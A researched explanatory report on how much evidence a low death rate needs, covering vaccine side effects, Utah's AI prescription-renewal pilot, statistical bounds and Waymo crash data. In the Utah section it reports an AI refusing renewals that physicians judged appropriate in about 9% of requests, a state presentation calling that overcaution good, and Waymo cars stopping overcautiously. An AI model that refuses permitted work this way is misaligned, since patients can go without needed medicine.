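Johnson & Johnson's vaccine was clearly better than no vaccine in every group, but it prevented fewer admissions than the mRNA vaccines and its side effects were more dangerous. Of the patients who developed clotting after it, 15% died. CDC had confirmed no deaths from myocarditis after an mRNA vaccine, and doctors judged that 91% of 47 young patients they followed up had fully or probably recovered. For men under 50, Johnson & Johnson's vaccine would still have looked safer on a simple count of side effects, because the mRNA vaccines caused more in total, 13 against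 9.

On 16 December 2021, the committee that advises CDC on vaccines voted 15 to 0 to recommend the mRNA vaccines over Johnson & Johnson's. It had endorsed Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in April, when mRNA doses were scarce, and again in July. By December the committee had learned of more clotting deaths, and anyone who wanted an mRNA vaccine could usually get one and avoid that risk. If 200 million adults had received Johnson & Johnson's vaccine and died of clotting at the rate in the table, about 114 would have died.

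The estimate of benefits applied only to that period because it used hospital admission rates from one week in November 2021. If COVID-19 had become a hundred times rarer, a million doses would have prevented only 37 admissions among women under 50 and caused 13 serious side effects. A vaccine can therefore become unacceptable as the disease becomes rarer, even if the vaccine's death rate doesn't change.

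The committee also considered that some prisons, homeless shelters and airports might offer only the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, which would concentrate the clotting cases among people vaccinated there.

### Harms that appear after release

Trials usually include too few people to detect harms as rare as these. At 0.6 deaths per million doses, even a trial that vaccinated 100,000 people would most likely have no clotting deaths. Regulators therefore need a second threshold after a product goes on sale, at which they warn users or pause or withdraw the product.

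US vaccine regulators get early warnings from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). The CDC describes it as a passive system, in which manufacturers must pass on any adverse event reported to them, while doctors and families can report one if they choose. The reports can reveal a problem but cannot by themselves show how common it is, because many people who are harmed never report it.

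VAERS revealed a problem with RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By July 1999, CDC had received reports of 15 vaccinated infants with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it. CDC recommended postponing the vaccine while it investigated. According to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, the investigation found one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. In October, CDC's advisers withdrew their recommendation of the vaccine and the manufacturer took it off the market.

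The size of the risk remained in dispute. A later study of more than a million children, covered in HealthDay's *Rotavirus Vaccine Danger Questioned*, estimated one extra hospital admission for every 66,000 to 302,000 infants. Lone Simonsen, who led the study, thought the CDC had been right to raise the alarm but had overestimated the danger.

Giving RotaShield to all of the roughly 4 million babies born each year in the United States would have caused 400 to 800 extra cases of bowel obstruction by CDC's estimate, or 13 to 61 by the later study's. Rotavirus put about 50,000 American children in hospital each year and killed 20 to 40. A vaccine that prevented half of those admissions would have kept far more children out of hospital than it put there, even at CDC's higher estimate, so hospital admissions alone cannot explain RotaShield's withdrawal. Rotavirus rarely killed American children,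 and parents might reasonably object more to an obstruction caused by a vaccine than to an infection. The same side effect would have mattered much less in a country where rotavirus killed many infants.

The withdrawal also left American infants without a rotavirus vaccine until RotaTeq came into use in 2006. CDC found no statistically significant risk of bowel obstruction in a trial of 71,725 infants (Damlo, 2007, *CDC Reports on Postmarketing Safety of the Rotateq Vaccine*). If half of them received the vaccine, a risk as high as CDC's estimate for RotaShield would have produced about four to seven extra cases. The rates in the later study would probably have produced none.

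Even a quick response comes too late for people who have already used the product. The Johnson & Johnson pause began after six reported cases, but 39 of the 54 patients in Oliver and colleagues' count had already been vaccinated by then. Some of the 39 had not yet fallen ill when the pause began, and others had clots outside the brain or were not yet in the official count. The warnings that followed did not make clotting less deadly. Five of the 39 earlier patients died, as did three of the 15 vaccinated after the pause, probably because the condition worsened too quickly for treatment to help.

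### An AI system that renews prescriptions

ISO 14971 covers a manufacturer's decisions about a device, but not the decision to use it in a particular clinical procedure. A doctor normally makes that decision, and can recognize when a device that suits most patients is wrong for the one being treated. An AI system that treats patients without a clinician makes that decision itself, so its developer cannot rely on a doctor to notice the exceptions.

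Utah is testing an AI from Doctronic, an American health technology company, that renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that in January the FDA had described the matter as outside its remit. A state office created to encourage experiments with AI, rather than the national drug regulator, is therefore weighing the risks against the benefits.

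The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts medical software in the highest risk class if treatment decisions based on it could cause death. An outside body must assess such software before it goes on sale. Like ISO 14971, the regulation sets no maximum death rate.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the safeguards. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The AI checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that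 a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

Doctors review fewer of the AI's decisions as the trial proceeds:

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Later accounts differ. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the first phase covers 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that doctors will check only 10% of cases in the second phase. The difference matters because the second phase is when mistaken renewals can start reaching patients before any doctor sees them.

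The list of 192 medicines excludes controlled substances such as opioids, but it includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots, and flecainide, which controls heart rhythm. Renewing these prescriptions is usually routine, but a wrong decision about any of them could kill someone.

### What the first results show

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician wanted more information before approving a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favour, because a second opinion could overturn a refusal but not an approval. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

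In the other 28% of cases, the AI did not recommend renewal. Physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these, or about 9% of all requests. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's presentation to its medical licensing board, calls this overcaution good. Overcaution is fairly harmless while a doctor takes over each case, but a patient who runs out of a blood thinner during the delay could have a stroke. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it does, the published agreement rates will be for an older version of the system.

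The state's presentation also reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but they could agree and both be wrong. Doctronic's proposal notes that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If those renewals get little thought, an AI could match them and still miss the same dangers. The AI could also be safer than current practice if it asks questions that busy doctors skip.

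After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with clinicians as at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities, though the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

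A clinician still authorised every renewal at that time, so the absence of incidents is evidence about the AI and the clinician together, as with a monitored robotaxi. The second phase will also provide little evidence about deaths, because 1,000 patients are too few to show a rare fatal mistake. Doctors who review the renewals may still notice dangerous mistakes that killed no one.

The benefits are even less certain. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines properly, and that difficulty getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. That would be about 37,500 deaths a year. If AI renewals prevented even a tenth of those deaths, the renewals could cause a considerable number of deaths and still save lives overall. But Pavelle's 30% includes people who cannot afford their medicine,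 whom a faster renewal would not help much. Utah's AI office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because Doctronic will measure most outcomes only in later phases.

### When Utah would stop the trial

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had made it, and in April it called for the trial's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician still reviewed every refill. The state has since removed one medicine from the list, tightened the requirements on medical records and clarified who is liable for mistakes.

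In October the state approved three more trials. One allows an AI from Nolla Health to write a patient's first prescription for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, described acne as "comparatively low risk" (KPCW, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). Another company, August AI, will renew prescriptions for stable adults after screening them for drug interactions and suicidal thoughts. Clinicians will initially check those refills before patients receive them (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). Starting with milder conditions limits the harm from each mistake, and the FAA takes a similar approach in its plan for learned systems in aircraft.

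Doctronic's agreement lists measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds for moving to the next phase. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but patients cannot tell how many injuries would lead it to do so.

Officials might never learn of the injuries. If Doctronic becomes aware of an adverse health outcome from a renewal, it must report it, but someone first has to suspect that the renewal caused it. Doctors noticed the vaccine clots because the combination of symptoms was unusual and the cases appeared soon after vaccination. A stroke caused by a mistaken renewal looks like any other stroke. Suppose a million patients would normally have 5,000 strokes a year and the AI caused 50 more. Chance alone often changes a total of that size by about 70 from one year to the next. Even if the state compared these patients with a million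 similar people whose doctors renewed their prescriptions, it would probably not detect the difference.

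## How much evidence a low death rate needs

If the AI in Utah's trial killed 1 patient in 1,000, there would still be a 37% chance that all 1,000 patients in the second phase survived. A record without deaths rules out only death rates high enough that someone would very probably have died by now, so an AI must be used a great deal before its record can show that its death rate is very low.

### The rule of three

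Suppose each use of a system carries a chance p of death, and the uses are independent. As in the earlier formula for N users, the chance of no deaths in m uses is about e^(−pm). It falls to 5% when:

e^(−pm) = 0.05, so pm = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3 ÷ m

If none of m patients die, statisticians call 3 ÷ m the 95% upper bound on the death rate. This shortcut is known as the rule of three. After 1,000 patients without a death, the bound is 3 in 1,000, which means that a system with a higher death rate would have had less than a 5% chance of causing no deaths in the test. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower than the bound, because that chance also depends on what was known before the test.

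A death raises the bound, because the chance of at most one death is e^(−pm) × (1 + pm), which doesn't fall to 5% until pm is about 4.74. For at most two deaths, pm must be about 6.30. The table lists how much use is needed to show that a system meets various limits, measured in the same unit as each limit.

| Limit | Uses needed with no deaths | With one death | With two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
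| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 630,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.74 million | 6.3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47.4 million | 63 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 474 million | 630 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.74 billion | 6.3 billion |

A firm should choose its column before the test starts. If it plans for no deaths but extends the test to the second column whenever one person dies, a system whose true death rate is exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

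Systems that are safer than the limit can also fail the no-deaths test. One with half the permitted death rate has only a 22% chance of passing, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. A firm that wants to be fairly sure of passing must therefore make its product much safer than the limit or pay for a longer test.

Correlated failures weaken the evidence further, because a million users in the same blackout are closer to one independent trial than to a million.

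### Proof that comes only after wide use

If a national cap allows D expected deaths a year among N users, each user's allowed risk is D ÷ N a year. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit takes 3N ÷ D user-years without a death. For 100 million users and a cap of 10 deaths, that is 30 million user-years, or 30% of a year's use by everyone. For a cap of one death, it is three years' use by everyone. A system may therefore have to be widely used before anyone can show that it meets the cap.

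*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes for every 100 million miles driven by people. The table shows how many miles driverless cars would need to drive for three kinds of proof, all at 95% confidence.

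| What the test must show | Using deaths | Using reported injuries | Using reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals that of human drivers | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

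The last row allows a 20% chance that the test misses a real improvement. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, showing it would take 215 billion miles. By then the comparison would be out of date, because the death rate from human driving also changes. It fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

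Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then without a fatal crash. Human drivers would average 0.014 deaths over that distance, so the cars' record provided almost no evidence about their death rate.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before sale. Larger fleets would gather the evidence faster. RAND calculated in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in about six weeks, but those cars would already be in public use. Waymo's fleet has since driven far enough for some of these comparisons, and the next section examines its record.

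### Software that must almost never fail

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about aircraft software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a 1-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

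Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then looked at two ways to shorten the test. Some engineers extrapolate from how fast a program improves as they repair it. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would be good enough after 23 bugs were fixed, but the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

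Some engineers have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the answer that most versions give. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in several billion hours. But if they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not show a single joint failure. It is also doubtful that versions fail independently in practice. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

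Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that if a program has run for t hours without failing, someone with no prior knowledge of it should put the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing at t ÷ (t + s). A program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting a million more. They also cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

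Both papers leave open that testing could be enough for some systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing would be enough for a program that received one input a month, if testers could check each input in a tenth of a second. Someone would still have to know which answers were wrong. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini denied having set any fixed numerical limit on what engineers can show. What engineers can show depends on the system and on what else people know about it.

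### Counting injuries instead of deaths

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. Human drivers cause one death for about every 71 reported injuries, and estimating automated cars' deaths from their injuries assumes the same ratio. Suppose automated cars cause half as many injuries per mile as human drivers, but one death for every 30 injuries. They would appear twice as safe if judged by injuries alone, but would kill 1.28 people per 100 million miles, 18% more than human drivers.

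In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes, because seat belts and airbags will still stop many crashes from becoming fatal. That argument is fair for people inside the car, but not for pedestrians. Thomas (2016), replying under the same title, added that the cars must face the same range of conditions as human drivers, and equally often.

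Minor crashes also often go unreported. Kalra and Paddock estimate that human drivers have 382 crashes per 100 million miles, twice the reported figure. A company that recorded every crash could therefore look twice as dangerous as human drivers even if its cars crashed equally often.

### Simulation

Engineers can use a simulator to concentrate on dangerous moments. Suppose a child runs in front of a car once every 100,000 miles, and the car kills the child in 1 of 10,000 such events, which works out to one death per billion miles. To rule out a higher rate, engineers would need 3 billion ordinary miles without a death, but only 30,000 simulated events without one.

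The saving depends on knowing how often children run out, and on simulated children behaving like real ones. If children run out ten times as often as assumed, the death rate is also ten times higher than estimated. A simulator also can't test for dangers that its designers left out. If there is a 10% chance that it omits something that would put the car over the limit, a clean simulation cannot justify more than 90% confidence that the car is within the limit, even after a trillion miles.

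Littlewood and Strigini observed that by 2011 computers had become fast enough to run very long simulated tests. They warned that the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the "oracle", the method for deciding whether each result was right. Judging medical advice is harder than checking whether a braking car hit anything, because it requires knowing what the patient should have done.

### Prior evidence and conservative Bayesian inference

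Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. In Bayesian inference, they state how confident they are before the test and then update that confidence with the results. But an optimistic starting belief can account for most of their final confidence. In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers limit this risk by stating only a partial belief and assuming the worst about everything else.

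For example, engineers might be able to defend a confidence a that the death rate is no higher than g, a goal stricter than the official limit L. The method puts all of that confidence exactly at g. It puts the remaining 1 − a just above L, where an unacceptable system would be hardest to detect. After m uses without a death:

confidence that the rate is within L = a·e^(−gm) ÷ [a·e^(−gm) + (1 − a)·e^(−Lm)]

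The table applies this to a car that must match the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, with a goal of one tenth of that rate.

| Confidence in the goal before the test | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Strong prior evidence shortens the test by almost three quarters compared with the rule of three, but sceptics need more miles than the rule requires. The 90% confidence is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its earlier projects. For someone who began with no view of the method, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Reaching 90% would therefore take eight earlier systems, similar to the new one and all known to have met the goal. Few developers of AI systems could produce such a list, and each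 system on it would itself have needed proof that it met the goal.

### A structured safety argument

A safety argument, often called a safety case, brings different kinds of evidence together. The developer states a main claim, for example that the car meets its death-rate limit in one city, and divides it into smaller claims about cameras, brakes, maps and remote staff, each of which needs its own evidence. A reviewer can then find the weakest claim and challenge it.

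The method assumes that the smaller claims together establish the main one. A danger that nobody thought of isn't covered by any claim, so it doesn't lower the calculated confidence. Even if reviewers are 99% confident in each of the ten claims an argument needs, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 10%.

Some of the evidence may be mathematical proof. NASA concluded that, because nobody can measure a failure rate of one in a billion, engineers must use formal methods to develop life-critical systems. These methods use logic to prove that a design has certain properties. Littlewood and Strigini had already argued that a proof applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that the description may be wrong. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

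Statistical tests may supply more of the evidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Updates and new places

Suppose a company drives 275 million miles without a death, split evenly among 11 successive versions of its software, or 25 million miles each. If all the miles count, the company has matched the human death rate. If only the latest version's miles count, the upper bound is 12 deaths per 100 million miles, 11 times higher. Which figure is more accurate depends on how much each update could have changed, and we can't determine that from mileage alone.

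A repair can make a program worse. Littlewood and Strigini observed that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix could do, so we can be confident that the program is at least as safe as before only if we are confident that the fix introduced no new fault. They saw long use without a failure as the only way to gain that confidence.

Moving self-driving cars to another city weakens the evidence that they are safe, even if their software doesn't change. Suppose they drive 300 million miles without a death in a city without snow, which puts the upper bound on their death rate there at 1 per 100 million miles. In the next city, one mile in ten is snowy, and the cars cause one death per million miles on snow. If their death rate on the other miles equals the upper bound, their overall rate in that city is 10.9 deaths per 100 million miles. The first city's record couldn't have ruled this out, because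 it included no driving on snow.

### A public limit with a statistical certificate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a test that a regulator could repeat after every update. A public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. They compare this to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some deaths in return for mobility. The developer must then show by a statistical test that the system complies, which doesn't require access to the model's internal workings.

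Their example is a camera system that brakes when it sees a pedestrian. They borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among causes such as glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise, according to how often each occurs. The test then works as follows:

1. Choose random images in which the neural network correctly detects a pedestrian.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of each image, for example by adding glare, within the range the authority has set.
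3. Run the copies through the network and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong answer.
4. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, rescale them mathematically and check again.
5. Use the fitted curve to calculate how often an altered copy would make the network choose a wrong answer.
6. Average the results for all the images and add a margin for sampling error.

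The system passes if the total is within the limit. The fifth step lets the test estimate failures that are too rare to appear in the sample, but it relies heavily on the bell curve. A 1-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, while the scores from 1,000 altered images will rarely lie much more than three away. The check in the fourth step therefore doesn't cover the far end of the curve, which the estimate is based on.

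Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee fails when the scores are not normally distributed, as often happens when random typing errors are added to text for a language model. They report that the estimates can still be accurate. In one such comparison, the method estimated a model's chance of coping at 94.44%, and an exact count gave 94.61%. That is close enough for many purposes, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times one in a billion.

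The margin in the last step is also a problem. Levy and Perl calculate it from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. A margin of t with 99% confidence requires about 2.3 ÷ t² images. If t is one in a billion, that is 2.3 billion billion images, which would take 73 years to process at a billion images a second. They recognise that the formula is conservative and that using it might mean rejecting systems that are safe enough.

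A more basic difficulty is that the test measures wrong answers per altered image, not deaths or even failures per hour. At ten images a second, an hour of driving contains 36,000 images. If a single wrong answer counted as a failure, the limit on the error rate per image would have to be about 1 in 36 trillion. If the car failed only after misreading 20 images in a row, the risk would depend on how long mistakes last, which a test of separate images cannot measure.

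The sample also leaves out the pedestrians whom the network misses in the original images. If the network misses 1 in 100 pedestrians in those images, it can pass the test and still be dangerous. And images of pedestrians can't show how often the car brakes hard for someone who isn't there and causes a crash behind it.

To get from wrong answers to deaths, an analyst would need several more figures:

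deaths per hour = dangerous encounters per hour × chance that the car fails to stop × chance that the person dies

If the car had one dangerous encounter every 1,000 hours, failed to stop in 1 of 10,000 encounters and killed the pedestrian in 1 of 10 collisions, it would kill one pedestrian every 100 million hours. The proposed certificate would cover only part of the rate of failing to stop. It also excludes deliberate attacks and conditions outside the approved range, for which Levy and Perl suggest a monitor that brings the car to a safe stop. Their braking example is a proof of concept with no measured failure rate, and they leave trials on a real system to future work.

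A regulator could adopt the first half of the proposal without the second, by publishing a limit and using injuries and deaths on the road to check compliance. It would then use altered images only to look for faults after an update. It would have to grant the first approval before most of the road evidence existed, so it should say beforehand how many deaths, over how many miles, would lead it to withdraw the approval.

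## Driverless cars and the comparison with human drivers

A driverless car has a positive risk balance if it causes less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. The test needs no fixed limit like aviation's one in a billion, because people's own driving supplies the limit. For deaths, the car passes if:

car's deaths per mile × miles it drives < human deaths per mile × human miles it replaces

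By mid-2026 Waymo's cars had driven enough miles to give a good estimate of their injury rate, but not of their death rate. The number of deaths human drivers would have caused instead depends on which drivers we choose for the comparison, and on how many of the robotaxis' miles a person would otherwise have driven.

### Which human driver?

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, estimates that 36,640 people died on the country's roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*). For the first half of 2026, it estimates 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*). The first half of the year is usually safer than the second, so a full year is a fairer baseline. In the 12 months to June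 2026, about 36,200 people died over some 3.34 trillion miles, or 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles, which is one every 92 million miles.

This average includes drunk drivers. Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that 11,904 of the 39,254 deaths in 2024 involved an alcohol-impaired driver and 11,288 involved speeding. The table below applies the 2024 shares to the latest death rate. Its last row is a range because some deaths involved both, and Potter doesn't say how many.

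| Baseline | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles without a death needed to show that a car is no worse |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 1.08 | 277 million |
| Leaving out deaths that involve a drunk driver | 0.75 | 400 million |
| Leaving out deaths that involve a drunk or speeding driver | 0.44 to 0.75 | 400 to 680 million |

The lower rows assume that drunk and speeding drivers cover only a small share of all miles. They are also somewhat too strict, because they leave out sober people hit by drunk drivers, and even an excellent driver cannot always avoid being hit.

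Britain's Automated Vehicles Act uses "careful and competent" human drivers as its standard. The last row roughly shows the rate that standard would imply in the United States. It could be less than half the average.

The right baseline depends on whose driving a driverless car replaces. Suppose a robotaxi causes 0.9 deaths per 100 million miles. It saves lives if it replaces a cross-section of today's driving, but it may make the roads more dangerous if it replaces driving by sober, careful people. If most of its customers are leaving bars at midnight, many of them would have driven worse than average, so comparing it with all drivers understates its benefit.

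Waymo compares its cars with the average driver because it wants to measure their effect on roads as they are now. It also says nobody can calculate separate crash rates for sober and drunk drivers, because nobody knows how many miles each group drives. It uses a stricter comparison, a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, to assess how well its software avoids collisions.

The age of the human-driven cars also affects the comparison, since newer models protect people better. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the average human-driven vehicle and 90% fewer than human-driven vehicles from 2018 to 2021. The choice of baseline hardly changes a result that large, but it would matter a great deal for a car only 20% safer than average.

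### How Waymo makes the comparison

Crash counts alone would make almost any growing fleet look more dangerous every year. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), but it also had many more cars on the road by then. Most of the crashes were minor. Across all Waymo's cities, about 41% of its reported collisions with other vehicles or fixed objects changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour.

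Waymo therefore compares rates per mile, and only for crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and human drivers' crashes from police records in the same counties, leaving out freeways. Busy districts have more crashes, so it gives extra weight to human crash rates in the areas where its cars drive most.

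NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury crash rate upward. The adjusted human rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo, which is 82% lower. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

The comparison also depends on whether analysts count crashes or the vehicles involved in them. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and then hits a human driver has the same record as either of them. Comparing its rate with the human rate of one crash per 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous.

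### Results for serious injuries

For crashes in which the police recorded a death or an incapacitating injury, Waymo reports a 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had. The table shows the numbers behind that percentage, calculated from Waymo's published rates.

| Area | Waymo's miles | Serious or fatal crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's serious or fatal crashes |
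|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 9.5 | 1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 33 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0 |
| All five | 271.3 million | 58 | 3 |

The difference between three crashes and the 58 expected is far too large to be luck. If we treat the human rate as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. For all injury crashes, where Waymo had about 183 against an expected 1,024, the interval is about 79% to 85%. These intervals account only for chance, not for mistakes in the benchmark.

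Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence. In its previous update, which covered about 220 million miles to March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported no serious crashes in Atlanta, where a typical driver would have had about 1.2. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of having none there.

The count of three may also be slightly low. Waymo relies on police reports to decide which crashes were serious, and lists a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. But even if three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be about 90%.

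A larger problem is that human and robotaxi miles differ in ways the benchmark does not account for. It does not adjust for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night, and none of the five areas has much snow. Robotaxis also drive empty between customers, with nobody inside who could be hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone in the crash, including people in other vehicles, and that crashes that set off an airbag, which can happen whether or not anyone is in the Waymo, fell by the same 82%. This is a good answer for injuries in general, but a less complete one for serious injuries, which we would most like to use as a guide to deaths.

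An outside study found a smaller reduction. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, covered crashes serious enough for a police report over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers overall, but only 35% below it in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, where the estimate rests on few crashes. Waymo's own figure for injury crashes in San Francisco is a 90% reduction. The two studies measured different kinds of crash over different periods, so they don't contradict each other, but calling robotaxis "90% safer" means little without specifying the type of crash.

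The reduction in injury crashes varied by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 that human drivers would have had. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than human drivers would have had, and these made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in another 12, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction. The reviewers concluded that Waymo could not have prevented most of the 78, but they relied on Waymo's own accounts, which other drivers sometimes dispute. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* describes an August 2026 collision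 after which two drivers said the Waymo had stopped for no apparent reason. Waymo said it had stopped for a pedestrian, and the police cited one of the drivers for following too closely.

The reviewers found that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were usually being too cautious. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car onto a freeway it was not equipped to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge, and the car stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV tried to pass it and struck a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain.

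Waymo's comparison would exclude that crash even if it covered freeways, because nothing touched the Waymo. The same rule applies to human drivers, since police records do not list a car that nobody hit. But the rule favours robotaxis if they stop in odd places more often than people do, and the earlier stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan suggest they might.

### Three deaths

By October 2026, three people had died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo. The company did not appear to be at fault in any of the crashes, according to the Los Angeles Times, and all three Waymos were empty.

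The first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle happened in San Francisco on 19 January 2025, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. A human-driven SUV travelling at high speed hit the car behind a Waymo that was waiting at a red light, causing a six-car pile-up that killed one person and injured five.

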